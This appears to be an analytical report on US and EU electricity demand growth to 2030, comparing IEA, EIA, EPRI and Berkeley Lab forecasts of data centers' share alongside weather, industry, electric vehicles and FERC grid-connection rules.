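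The result is sensitive to small changes in those other buildings' electricity use. They used about 1,260 TWh in 2024, so a 1% change is about 13 TWh. If their use grew by 1%, data centers could have added only 29 TWh, a third of national growth. If it fell by 1%, data centers could have added 55 TWh, more than 60% of national growth.

The sales data could understate data centers' growth in two ways. First, a utility may count a very large data center as an industrial customer. Industrial customers use about a quarter of US electricity, so their 0.7% growth is only about 7 TWh, which can't include much growth from data centers unless factories cut their own use. Second, some data centers generate some of their own power, which isn't counted as a sale. Neither gap seems large enough to rule out a share below the IEA's figure. Under reasonable assumptions, the sales data are consistent with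 a share from about a third to a half, which puts the IEA's figure at the upper end.

Electricity sales by state are stronger evidence that data centers contributed to demand growth, though they don't show exactly how much. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, and Texas has one of the fastest-growing. According to the EIA, annual commercial sales rose by about 14 TWh in Virginia and 13 TWh in Texas between 2019 and 2023. They rose by only about 14 TWh nationwide, so combined commercial sales in the other states fell.

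Virginia is the more convincing case because it has had no population boom comparable to Texas's to explain the rise. Texas has also gained many residents, who bring new shops, schools and offices, and it hosts large cryptocurrency mines, which the laboratory leaves out of its data-center total. These figures stop before national demand took off, so they show where data centers had already changed the trend but can't be used to determine the share for 2025.

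### Weather, industry and electrification

In February, the IEA said that buildings, a sector that includes data centers, accounted for over 70% of demand growth in both 2024 and 2025. In April, it put the share for 2025 at 80%. The two figures are consistent, because 80% is over 70% and the February data for 2025 were preliminary, but they imply different amounts of growth from buildings other than data centers. If the share was 70%, buildings added 62 TWh in 2025, of which 17 TWh came from outside data centers, compared with 26 TWh out of 71 TWh if the share was 80%.

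Heating probably accounted for much of that. Heating degree days, a measure of cold weather, rose by nearly 10% in 2025. Each day adds the number of degrees by which its average temperature falls below a base, usually 65°F in the United States, so a day that averages 35°F adds 30. Cooling degree days measure heat in the same way, by counting degrees above the base.

The IEA does not give the effect of the colder winter in terawatt-hours, so the estimate here is a rough one. Electric heating in US homes and commercial buildings uses roughly 200 TWh a year. If this use rises in proportion to heating degree days, the colder winter added about 20 TWh, more than a fifth of the year's growth.

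Electric vehicles added much less. A car that travels 12,000 miles a year and uses 0.3 kWh per mile needs 3,600 kWh. Americans buy roughly 1.5 million plug-in cars a year, so each year's sales add about 5 TWh, or less if some replace older electric cars. New heat pumps probably added even less. A heat pump uses about 4,000 kWh of electricity to supply a house with 12,000 kWh of heat, so half a million houses switching from gas or oil would add 2 TWh.

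| Source of growth in 2025 | Increase (TWh) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 42–45 | Smith and colleagues; IEA |
| Colder winter | about 20 | 10% of an assumed 200 TWh |
| Industry | about 7 | 0.7% growth in the EIA's figures |
| Electric vehicles | about 5 | 1.5 million new plug-in cars |
| Heat pumps, air conditioning, other uses and errors | 12–15 | Remainder |
| Total | 89 | IEA |

The last line before the total is a remainder, so it includes any errors in the lines above it. If data centers added only 30 TWh, for example, the remainder would roughly double. Industry and vehicles together come to about 12 TWh here, which fits the IEA's 80% share for buildings better than the 70% share.

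On these figures, electrification accounted for less than a tenth of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025, and industry's share was also small. Other growth as a whole, including growth due to the weather, made up about 40% of the total.

Data centers' share of demand growth depends on how much of the growth was due to weather. Without the extra 20 TWh of heating, demand would have grown by about 69 TWh, or 1.7%, and the 42 to 45 TWh added by data centers would have been more than 60% of the increase. This adjustment leaves out cooling, and the summer of 2024 was hot. If less air conditioning in 2025 offset part of the extra heating, the net effect of the weather was smaller than 20 TWh and the adjusted share is closer to half.

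Electricity use outside data centers was shrinking before 2024, but the decline seems to have stopped. In 2025 that use rose by 47 TWh, or about 27 TWh (0.7%) after subtracting the effect of the winter, even after an unusually hot 2024. However, 27 TWh is small enough that errors in the data-center or heating estimates could account for a good part of it.

The effect of weather on demand growth is harder to separate out for 2024. Buildings accounted for over 70% of growth that year, or at least 79 TWh. Data centers added about 24 TWh of this, so homes and other commercial buildings added at least 55 TWh. Air conditioning uses about a tenth of US electricity, or roughly 400 TWh, so heat could explain all 55 TWh only if cooling degree days had risen by about 14%, a very large change for one year. Heat probably explains part of the increase, and the rest must have come from growth in other household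 and commercial uses.

### Growth in 2026

US electricity consumption set a record for the second year running in 2025, and the EIA's July outlook forecast another in 2026 (SEJ, *US Power Use To Beat Record Highs In 2026 And 2027*, 2026). In September the EIA forecast growth of 2% for 2026, which *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027* (Walton, 2026) attributes to data centers and expanding manufacturing. By October the forecast was 2.2%, according to Enerdata. The IEA's mid-year update puts growth close to 2%, led by data centers, air conditioning and industry. Applied to the IEA's total for 2025, these rates imply an increase of about 85 to 93 TWh, similar to the increase in 2025.

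Cold weather explains little of the growth in demand this time. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts last winter's temperatures close to the ten-year average. Summer heat did contribute. Gas-fired plants generated a record 722 TWh in the four months through September, 4% more than a year earlier, and renewable generation rose by 13% to 380 TWh, according to EconoTimes' *US natural gas power generation hits summer record, EIA says* (2026), which cites heat and growing commercial demand. The two increases total about 72 TWh, but demand grew by less than that if gas and renewables displaced coal, as the falling coal share in the EIA's outlook suggests.

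Growth in electricity demand is becoming more concentrated in the commercial sector. The EIA expects commercial consumption to rise by 3.7% in 2026, or about 55 TWh, around 60% of all growth. It expects industrial consumption to rise by 1.2%, or about 12 TWh, which is faster than in 2025 but still a small increase.

The laboratory's projection for 2026 is hard to reconcile with the EIA's forecast. Smith and colleagues expect data centers' use to grow by 29%, from about 234 TWh to 302 TWh. That increase of 68 TWh exceeds the 55 TWh of growth the EIA expects from data centers and all other commercial customers combined. Both can be right only if the rest of the commercial sector cuts its use by about 1%, or if data centers generate much of the power for the new computing themselves. Otherwise, the laboratory's projection is more likely to be wrong, because it relies on shipments that had not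 yet happened and assumes that companies can plug in the servers they buy on schedule.

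## The United States to 2030

The IEA expects US electricity demand to reach 4,657 TWh in 2030, 426 TWh more than in 2025. That is growth of 1.9% a year, more than twice the average of the past decade but slightly slower than in 2024 or 2025.

*Electricity 2026* gives data centers' share of the growth in US electricity demand to 2030 as "about 50%" in its chapter on demand, "almost half" in its pages on the United States, and more than half in its overview of the Americas. "Almost half" best fits the tables in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a special report from the spring, which put US data centers' use at 224 TWh in 2025 and 426 TWh in 2030. That increase of 202 TWh is 47% of the growth in total US demand, which by coincidence is also 426 TWh.

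The same tables go back to 2023, so the forecast can be set beside the two years of growth that came before it.

| TWh per year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026–2030, forecast average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in US demand | 113 | 89 | 85 |
| Increase at data centers | 29 | 41 | 40 |
| Increase in all other uses | 84 | 48 | 45 |
| Data centers' share of growth | 26% | 46% | 47% |

The IEA forecasts that US electricity demand will grow by about as much in each year from 2026 to 2030 as it did in 2025. This is a cautious assumption for data centers, because adding 40 TWh every year would lower their growth rate from 22% in 2025 to an average of about 14%.

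The forecast for uses other than data centers is more optimistic. These uses added 48 TWh in 2025, but about 20 TWh of that was extra heating in a cold winter. To meet the forecast of 45 TWh a year in normal weather, their underlying growth would have to increase by more than half. If they stopped growing again, as before 2024, US demand would rise by only 0.9% a year, all of it from data centers.

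### From terawatt-hours to gigawatts

News reports usually give the size of data centers in gigawatts (GW), a measure of power, while demand forecasts are in terawatt-hours (TWh), a measure of energy. Half of the US increase is 213 TWh. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of 24 GW.

The capacity that companies must build is larger, because no data center runs at its maximum all year:

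capacity = average power ÷ share of capacity in use

| Share of capacity in use | Capacity needed for 213 TWh a year (GW) | Where the share comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | A busy, fully equipped site |
| 75% | 32 | Average of the largest companies' sites that EPRI examined |
| 57% | 43 | EPRI's average for smaller sites that rent out space |
| 50% | 49 | Berkeley Lab's assumption for grid connections |

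The two averages from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the power industry, appear in the IEA's special report. The IEA's own figures are close to those in the bottom row, with US data-center capacity rising from 52 to 100 GW. On average, about half of that capacity is in use, because operators install spare equipment in case something fails, ask for larger grid connections than they need at first, and fill their buildings with servers over several years.

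So 24 GW, 30 GW and 49 GW can all describe the same growth. Multiplying 49 GW of new capacity by 8,760 hours gives 429 TWh, twice the correct figure.

### The other half of the growth

The IEA expects the rest of the increase to come from air conditioning and heat pumps, industry, and electric vehicles. Within industry, it cites companies moving production back to the United States and new semiconductor and battery plants. Its text doesn't give a figure for each source, but a rough split can be estimated by assuming each keeps growing at about its present pace.

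| Use | Increase, 2025–2030 (TWh) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 202 | IEA |
| Industry | about 60 | 1.2% a year, the EIA's rate for 2026 |
| Electric vehicles | about 25 | 1.5 million plug-in cars sold each year |
| Heat pumps that replace fuels | about 10 | Half a million houses a year |
| Air conditioning and all other uses | about 130 | Remainder |
| Total | 426 | IEA |

Semiconductor and battery plants each use a lot of electricity, but there are not many of them. A 200-megawatt chip factory running at 80% of capacity would use 1.4 TWh a year, so it would take more than 40 of them to use 60 TWh. Most of the industrial growth would have to come from ordinary factories, whose electricity use has mostly been flat or falling since 2000.

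The remainder is the weakest part of the forecast. Homes and commercial buildings other than data centers use roughly 2,800 TWh, so adding 130 TWh means growth of about 0.9% a year. Air conditioning could account for about half of the increase. It uses around 400 TWh now, and growth of 3% a year would add 64 TWh by 2030. The other half would have to come from more people, buildings and appliances, although more efficient lighting and equipment held demand down in these buildings for fifteen years.

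On these assumptions, electrification adds about 35 TWh, or 8% of the total. Most of the increase in US demand would still come from data centers and ordinary growth in existing uses.

### The repeal of the tax credits

In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which repealed or phased out many federal tax credits for clean energy. Buyers of new electric cars lost a credit of up to $7,500 at the end of September 2025, and households lost a credit of up to $2,000 for heat pumps at the end of that year.

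With fewer electric cars and heat pumps, total demand grows less, so data centers' share of the growth rises even though their own growth is the same. The effect is small. If the repeal halves the 35 TWh of growth from electrification, total growth falls to about 409 TWh and the data-center share rises from 47% to 49%. If growth from electrification had instead doubled under the old credits, the share would have been 44%.

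The repeal matters more for electricity demand after 2030. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Harnessing Large Load Growth* describes a medium-growth projection in which electric vehicles use more electricity than data centers by 2036. That looks unlikely given current sales. The IEA expects data centers to use 426 TWh in 2030. About 118 million electric cars would use that much at 3,600 kWh a year each, and Americans buy about 1.5 million plug-in cars a year. Electric trucks and buses would lower the number of cars needed, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

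The same law also pushes down data centers' share of demand growth by limiting new supply. Largely because of the policy changes of 2025, the IEA cut its forecast of new US renewable capacity for 2026 to 2030 by almost half, to just under 250 GW. Solar farms are among the quickest power plants to build, so if there are fewer of them, some data centers will wait longer for electricity. The repeal's net effect on the share is therefore probably a percentage point or two, in either direction.

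### Rival forecasts

Other organizations expect much faster growth than the IEA does. They measure different things, which makes the disagreement look more confusing than it is.

EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives three scenarios for data centers in 2030 and the corresponding growth in total US load. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, collects forecasts from utilities and grid operators. Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab use NERC's 2025 assessment to express their estimate as a share of US electricity, and their figures imply a NERC total of about 5,500 TWh for 2030. The consulting firm Grid Strategies also adds up utilities' forecasts, but for peak demand, the highest level demand reaches in a year. Another consulting firm, ICF, looks as far as 2035, according to Howland's *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to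 come online by 2030* (2026).

| Forecaster | Date | Horizon | Measure | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | October 2026 | 2026 | Growth in US electricity use | 2.2% |
| IEA | February 2026 | 2030 | Growth in US electricity demand | 1.9% a year |
| EPRI | February 2026 | 2030 | Growth in total US load | 2% to 3.6% a year |
| NERC | 2025 assessment | 2030 | Total US electricity use | about 5,500 TWh, or 5% a year from 2024 |
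| ICF | June 2026 | 2035 | Growth in US electricity use | 39% in all |
| Grid Strategies | November 2025 | 2030 | Growth in peak demand | 166 GW |
| IEA | Spring 2026 | 2030 | Data centers' use | 426 TWh |
| EPRI | February 2026 | 2030 | Data centers' use | 380 to 790 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | 2030 | Data centers' use | 649 TWh (range 521 to 843) |

The IEA's forecast is close to EPRI's low scenario. Its figures imply that data centers will use 9.1% of US electricity in 2030, compared with 9% in EPRI's scenario. The totals based on utilities' forecasts are much higher. The IEA's increase of 426 TWh is equivalent to an average of 49 GW, while the utilities' forecasts add up to a 166 GW increase in peak demand. Peak demand can rise by more than average demand, but this increase is over three times as large.

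Berkeley Lab's estimate is harder to dismiss because the laboratory, like the IEA, works from server shipments. Its central figure for 2030 is 223 TWh higher than the IEA's. The laboratory expects data centers to add about 415 TWh of demand from 2025 to 2030, almost as much as the IEA expects the entire country to add.

Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments, and they compare their figure with an IEA projection from early 2025. The IEA has since updated its model with newer shipment data and its 2030 figure hardly changed, so shipment assumptions can't be the full explanation. The growth in chip numbers also looks similar. The IEA projects that annual worldwide shipments of accelerators, the specialized chips used for AI, will reach 2.2 times their 2025 level by 2030. The laboratory's source projects a rise from just over 7 million in 2024 to 19 million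 in 2030, which is the same multiple if shipments rose by about a quarter in 2025.

More of the difference probably comes from where the chips are installed and whether they can get power. The laboratory counts every custom AI chip as installed in the United States. It leaves out possible changes in supply chains and grid power availability because it considers quantifying them speculative, whereas the IEA allows for such limits. The laboratory's number is therefore better read as what the chip industry's sales plans imply, and the IEA's as a rough estimate of how much of that the country can build and power.

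Data centers' share of demand growth depends heavily on which forecast of their electricity use is right. If the laboratory's 415 TWh of data center growth is added to the IEA's 224 TWh for other uses, total demand grows by 2.9% a year and data centers account for 65% of the increase. Smith and colleagues estimate a share of only 33% for 2024 to 2030, because they take the rest of the growth from NERC. *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 40% for the next five years.

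The 33% is almost certainly too low. For it to be right, uses other than data centers would have to add 926 TWh in six years, or about 154 TWh a year, but they added 84 TWh in 2024 and 48 TWh in 2025. More likely, the utilities' forecasts include many more data centers than the laboratory counts, and part of the 926 TWh is data center demand.

### Connection requests and chip shipments

Utilities start their forecasts from connection requests. A developer planning a data center asks the local utility or grid operator for a certain amount of power, which then studies whether the grid can supply it. Pending requests form a queue.

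Requesting a grid connection costs little compared with building a data center, so developers file more requests than they intend to use. Suppose a company wants one 500-megawatt site and applies to three utilities to see which can connect it soonest. Its requests add 1,500 megawatts to the utilities' combined queues. A forecaster who counts all of it as constant demand gets 13.1 TWh a year. The company builds one site and uses half of its connection on average, or 2.2 TWh a year. The forecast is six times the actual demand, even though each utility reported its queue correctly.

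Chip shipments don't allow this kind of double counting because a chip can only be in one building. The output of a few factories, which analysts follow closely, also limits the number of chips, whereas a queue has no such physical limit. Estimates based on shipments can still be wrong about how long the chips last or how heavily they are used.

The queue in Texas shows that requests to connect to the grid can far exceed expected demand. According to the IEA, requests from large loads there grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to 130 GW four months later and more than 230 GW in January 2026. Data centers made up about three-quarters of the queue in December 2024. The highest demand the Texas grid had ever served was 85 GW, a record it has since broken. The IEA forecasts that the whole United States will need only 48 GW of new data-center capacity by 2030, about a fifth of the Texas queue.

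EPRI also starts from projects, but it discounts them by how far along they are. Its low scenario includes most of the data centers under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. Its medium scenario, in which data centers use 13% of US electricity, includes everything under construction, 75% of advanced plans and 10% of early ones. Its high scenario, at 17%, includes everything under construction, all advanced plans and 30% of early ones. The scenarios range from 380 to 790 TWh, mostly because of the choice of discount, which is a judgment. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh falls within that range, although it excludes cryptocurrency mining, which EPRI counts. A forecast based on projects can therefore agree with one based on chips if the forecaster discounts the projects heavily enough.

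### How past forecasts have held up

Forecasts of data center electricity demand have risen recently. In May 2024 EPRI estimated that data centers would use 4.6% to 9.1% of US electricity by 2030, according to S&P Global (2024). Less than two years later, EPRI raised that range to 9% to 17%. It puts the increase at about 60% and attributes it to a surge in announced projects and in construction.

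Revisions of this sort reflect announcements more than electricity use. Only one forecast can so far be even partly checked against actual data, and it was slightly high. In December 2024 Shehabi and colleagues projected that US data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, a range also given in Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028*. The laboratory's new estimate for 2024 is at the bottom of the range it had projected for that year, partly because manufacturers shipped fewer graphics chips than it had assumed. Its new central figure for 2028, 464 TWh, is near the middle of the old range.

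That apparent stability reflects two opposite changes. The laboratory's supplier of shipment data has cut its forecasts of chip numbers for 2030 by as much as half, but has substantially raised its revenue forecasts. Companies are buying fewer chips than analysts expected, but more powerful ones that each draw more electricity. The two revisions roughly cancel out for 2028, but they need not always do so.

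The IEA has changed its forecast least. *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*, which it published in April 2025, already projected that data centers would account for almost half of US growth, and the agency then put their use in 2030 at about 430 TWh. This year it considered raising the forecast because investment was booming and project lists were growing, but decided against it because equipment shortages had also worsened.

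Utilities have a longer and worse forecasting record. Many kept predicting growth through the years when demand was flat. They also have reason to overestimate demand, because a regulated utility earns a return on the power plants and lines it builds, and customers blame it more for a blackout than for an underused plant.

### Reasons growth could fall short

The shortages will last for much of the forecast period. The IEA reports waits of two to three years for transformers and about five years for gas turbines. In many places a grid connection takes five to ten years, while a developer can build a data center in one or two. ICF finds no spare capacity for growth after 2027 in Texas or in the area served by PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. Ascend Analytics estimates that more than 80% of the new large loads with connection requests in Texas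 will have no matching generation by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*).

That last figure is less alarming than it sounds. If most of the requests are duplicates or speculative, the United States can still meet the IEA's forecast without generation for 80% of them.

Memory chips are a firmer limit in the near term. AI processors need a fast type called high-bandwidth memory, which the IEA expects to remain in short supply until at least late 2027. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Analysts estimate that factories worldwide can make enough memory for about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027.

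That ceiling allows a rough test of the rival forecasts. The United States accounts for 43% of the world's new data-center capacity in the IEA's tables. At that share, it would get about 11 GW of AI servers a year. If those servers draw between 30% and 60% of their rated power on average, and cooling and other overhead add 14.5%, they would use 33 to 66 TWh. The IEA's 40 TWh a year is within that range, while Berkeley Lab's projection of 68 TWh for 2026 and about 80 TWh a year for 2027 and 2028 is above it. The range excludes demand from ordinary servers and savings from retirements, but Berkeley Lab's projection still seems to require that the United States get well over 43% of the world's AI chips, which is possible given where the largest buyers are.

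A shortage of money could limit data center growth before a shortage of chips does. The IEA's forecast implies worldwide spending on data centers of $3.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030, more than technology companies can pay for out of their earnings. They issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025, and by early 2026 investors had become more cautious about companies whose spending outpaced their income from AI. Local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, in one quarter of 2025.

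The argument that efficiency gains will limit data centers' electricity demand held in the 2010s but is weaker now. The electricity needed for a given AI task has fallen by a factor of ten or more each year, much faster than it ever fell for ordinary computing. But a data center's consumption depends on how many chips it contains and how hard they run. Efficiency gains save electricity only if companies buy fewer chips as a result, and at present they buy all the chips they can get.

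### Reasons growth could be higher

Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and plan to invest about 75% more in 2026, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Some of this money goes to other countries, and some covers rising chip prices. Still, the planned increase seems hard to reconcile with a forecast in which US data centers add no more electricity use each year than they did in 2025.

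The other reason is that people are turning to AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps, using other software as they go. The IEA estimates that a graphics chip uses about 0.05 watt-hours to produce a short text answer and about 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much, to run an agent that uses the same model and reasons at length. Tenfold efficiency gains each year would offset that increase in three years if the number of tasks stayed the same, but people are asking for many more. The major AI providers reported that their active users tripled over the past year.

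AI agents could also raise electricity use without more chips, because they can work overnight without users present, when inference servers would otherwise be idle. Smith and colleagues' higher assumptions for inference raise their 2030 estimate from 649 to 782 TWh with the same machines. A chip shortage would not prevent this increase and would probably encourage it, since operators have more reason to keep scarce chips in use.

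The IEA's alternative cases don't leave much room for such surprises. The IEA publishes them only for the world, and they range from 12% below its main forecast to 7% above. If the same percentages held for the United States, data centers would use about 375 to 455 TWh in 2030. Berkeley Lab's lowest combination of assumptions gives 521 TWh. The two groups use similar methods, but their ranges do not overlap, so at least one of them is too confident.

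The IEA's forecast of 426 TWh for data centers looks more likely to be too low than too high. Demand would reach that level by repeating 2025's growth each year, and it could grow faster even with the memory shortage. The forecast for other uses looks more likely to be too high, because it depends on faster underlying growth in homes, shops and factories. These errors would partly cancel in the total, so growth of about 2% a year is a reasonable expectation. But both would make the IEA's estimate of data centers' share of growth too low. Data centers could easily account for 60% of US growth to 2030, and the IEA's "almost half" is closer to the bottom of the plausible range than to the middle.

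### On-site generation

Some developers avoid the queue by building their own power plants, nearly always fueled by natural gas. Engineers call these plants "behind the meter" because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter.

Sources differ on whether this electricity counts as demand. The IEA calculates demand from generation, so it includes on-site power if national statistics capture it. EPRI and Berkeley Lab estimate how much electricity data centers consume, regardless of who generates it. The EIA's sales figures exclude on-site power, but its total consumption figures include electricity that companies generate for themselves. Grid operators generally forecast only the load they have to serve.

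These differences could matter if developers carry out their plans. About a third of planned US data centers would generate power behind the meter, according to a study by research firm Cleanview cited in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. If a third of the IEA's 202 TWh of growth were generated that way, sales figures would miss about 67 TWh.

Most of the on-site power plants planned for data centers will not be running by 2030. The IEA used satellite images to track 50 GW of this planned capacity, and in February 2026 construction had not begun on 75% of it. The plants are expensive because data centers need almost uninterrupted power, and a gas turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time. A 1 GW data center that relies on its own turbines therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbine capacity. With less reliable turbines, the electricity costs about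 $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, compared with as little as $60 from the grid for large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana. Developers also face a five-year wait for turbines.

The IEA projects that on-site plants will cover only 6% to 13% of the growth in US data-center capacity to 2030. That is about 12 to 26 TWh, or 3% to 6% of the growth in total demand. Leaving out this on-site supply would make US demand growth look only slightly slower than it is.

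### Federal rules for connecting large loads

The federal government has tried to shorten the wait for a grid connection. On October 23, 2025, the Secretary of Energy directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, to consider a national rule for connecting large loads. One proposal would have let a developer file a single request for a data center and the power plant beside it. FERC later promised to act by the end of June 2026, according to the Troutman Energy Report.

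On June 18, FERC sent a separate "show cause" order to each regional grid operator under its authority rather than writing a national rule. The orders require each operator either to defend its existing rules as fair or to propose better ones. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak of at least 50 megawatts.

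FERC issued individual orders to grid operators instead of a national rule mainly to act faster and limit lawsuits. The law firm Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) explains that after a national rule, every transmission owner has to file its own version for approval, and litigation follows. Individual orders put the burden on each operator and give opponents less to challenge. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, defended the orders as legally durable and suited to regional differences, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Another commissioner, David LaCerte, warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own, as reported in Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026).

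In October 2026 FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut off power at times to large loads that had not brought new generation to match their demand. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026).

The operators filed their answers to the June orders on November 16. Five operators proposed distinct plans, according to Patel's *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (2026). PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single year-long review, which revives part of the original idea. Other operators concentrated on customers that can reduce their use when the grid is short of power, rules for those that bring their own generation, and making costs clearer, according to Howland's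 *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). FERC still has to decide on the plans.

Even quick approval would add little demand before about 2028. A developer that applied under PJM's new process in 2027 would get its answer in 2028, and would then need transformers and perhaps new transmission lines. FERC also has little authority over the Texas grid, where the queue is long. The reforms could change forecasts before they change electricity use. If operators require larger deposits and proof that a project is ready, developers will withdraw duplicate requests, and the utilities' forecasts should come down toward those based on chips.

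## The European Union

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Europe lost most of its Russian gas, power prices soared and many factories in the European Union cut production. Industrial electricity use fell by about 6% in both 2022 and 2023. Total electricity demand fell by about 3% in each year, to levels last seen two decades before, according to the IEA's *Strong growth in electricity demand is heralding a new Age of Electricity*, which summarizes the previous edition of its yearly report. Demand then rose by 1.6% (about 39 TWh) in 2024 and 0.9% (about 23 TWh) in 2025.

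Weather accounted for about a third of the increase in 2025. The IEA estimates that demand would have grown by about 0.6%, or 15 TWh, if the weather had been the same as in 2024. The winter was colder than the one before in much of the EU, though not in the north. Air conditioner use rose overall because a hotter summer in countries such as Spain and France outweighed milder weather elsewhere. This estimate compares 2025 with 2024 rather than with an average year, so it can't show whether 2025 was harsh or 2024 was mild.

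The IEA's figures include the power that households and businesses generate and use themselves, so rooftop solar does not explain the slow growth. The agency's later estimate of growth in 2025 is only slightly higher, at 1%.

### Recovery and new growth

The IEA expects EU demand to rise from 2,492 TWh in 2025 to 2,787 TWh in 2030. That is an increase of 295 TWh, or 2.3% a year, which the agency's summary rounds to "around 2%". About 90 TWh of this growth, or 30%, would only replace demand lost since 2021. This estimate puts 2021 demand at about 2,580 TWh, calculated from the 2023 level and the 3% falls in 2022 and 2023. Because the IEA rounds both falls, the lost demand could be anywhere from about 65 to 115 TWh.

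The table splits the totals into industry and everything else. It assumes that industry used 36% of EU electricity in 2021 and applies the IEA's growth rates from there.

| TWh | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2030, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 930 | 820 | 840 | 890 |
| All other uses | 1,650 | 1,610 | 1,650 | 1,900 |
| Total | 2,580 | 2,430 | 2,490 | 2,790 |

By 2025, electricity use in homes, shops, offices and transport had returned to its 2021 level, so the whole remaining gap was in industry. The IEA expects industry to add about 50 TWh by 2030, only a little over half of its shortfall. Total demand will pass its 2021 level because other uses have grown, while industry will still use less than it did before the crisis.

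Calling the forecast a "recovery" is therefore generous. Electricity demand outside industry grew by about 23 TWh a year in 2024 and 2025, partly because of the weather. It would have to grow by about 49 TWh a year, more than twice as much, to reach the IEA's forecast total.

The IEA has pushed back its forecast for when EU electricity demand will return to its 2021 level, from 2027 at the earliest in the previous edition to 2028 in the current one. In mid-2025, the IEA's *Global electricity demand on course to expand robustly in 2025 and 2026* forecast EU demand to grow by 1.1% that year, slightly more than it did.

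At a steady 2.3% a year, demand would reach about 2,610 TWh in 2027 and pass the 2021 level a year earlier than the IEA now expects. The agency probably assumes weaker growth in the first two years and stronger growth after that, as it does explicitly for France, although rounding could explain part of the difference. If so, much of the forecast increase would come in 2028 or later, the period for which current data are least informative.

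### Where the growth would come from

Transport would add more than 100 TWh by 2030, according to the IEA, and buildings somewhat more than that. Subtracting industry and transport from the total leaves about 140 TWh for buildings. Data centers provide what the agency calls a "sizeable share" of this, but cooling, heat pumps and growth in the commercial sector provide most of it. Data centers therefore add less than 70 TWh, or under a quarter of all EU growth, compared with almost half in the IEA's US forecast. (Ireland, where they have dominated growth, is an exception.)

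| Use | Increase, 2025–2030 (TWh) | Share of growth | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | about 105 | 36% | IEA's "more than 100" |
| Industry | about 50 | 17% | IEA |
| Heat pumps that replace boilers | about 20 | 7% | One million a year |
| Data centers, cooling and all other uses | about 120 | 41% | Remainder |
| Total | 295 | 100% | IEA |

Electrification makes up about 125 TWh, or 42%, of this growth, not counting factories that switch from gas to electricity. The comparable estimate for the United States was 8%. European growth depends on what millions of drivers and homeowners buy, unlike American growth, which depends mainly on how many data centers a few companies build.

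### Electric cars, vans and trucks

An electric car that travels 12,000 km a year at 0.18 kWh per kilometer uses 2,160 kWh, so a million of them use about 2.2 TWh. The EU would need 46 million more electric cars for cars alone to add 100 TWh. It has roughly 250 million cars, of which roughly 8 million were fully electric at the end of 2025.

Sales are growing quickly, but from a level far below what that fleet requires. EU buyers registered more than 2.21 million battery-electric cars in the first ten months of 2026, up 50% from a year earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's car market grew by 5.4% over the past 10 months* (2026). Their market share rose from 16.4% to 23.4% over the same period. In October, buyers registered 279,799, up 61.4%, according to Nedelea's *EVs Outsold Gas And Diesel Cars Combined In The EU In October* (2026). That was 30% of all new cars. Two more months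 at October's level would bring the year's total to about 2.8 million.

The next table shows how much different sales paths would add to electricity demand. The higher per-car figure assumes 15,000 km a year at 0.21 kWh per kilometer, or 3,150 kWh a year. New cars and company cars tend to be driven farther than old ones, and charging loses roughly a tenth of the electricity, so the true average may be closer to this figure than to the lower one.

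| Electric car sales, 2026–2030 | Cars added (millions) | At 2,160 kWh each (TWh) | At 3,150 kWh each (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at 2.8 million a year | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Growing by 25% a year | 23 | 50 | 72 |
| Growing by 50% a year until every new car is electric | 34 | 74 | 107 |

All three rows slightly overstate the effect on demand in 2030, because cars bought that year will run for only part of it. Even so, cars alone reach 100 TWh only in the most extreme case, in which buyers stop choosing petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030 and drive their electric cars a lot.

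Plug-in hybrids and a few minor fuels made up 12.9% of the market, or at most 1.5 million cars a year. If plug-in hybrids run on electricity half the time, five years of sales would add only about 8 TWh.

Heavy vehicles could add much more, because each uses so much electricity. A truck that covers 100,000 km a year at 1.2 kWh per kilometer needs 120,000 kWh, as much as 56 cars at the lower figure. A delivery van that covers 20,000 km at 0.3 kWh per kilometer needs 6,000 kWh. One way to reach 100 TWh is the following mix:

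| Vehicles added by 2030 | Number | Electricity (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 23 million | 60 |
| Plug-in hybrids | 7 million | 8 |
| Electric vans | 2 million | 12 |
| Electric trucks | 170,000 | 20 |
| Total | | 100 |

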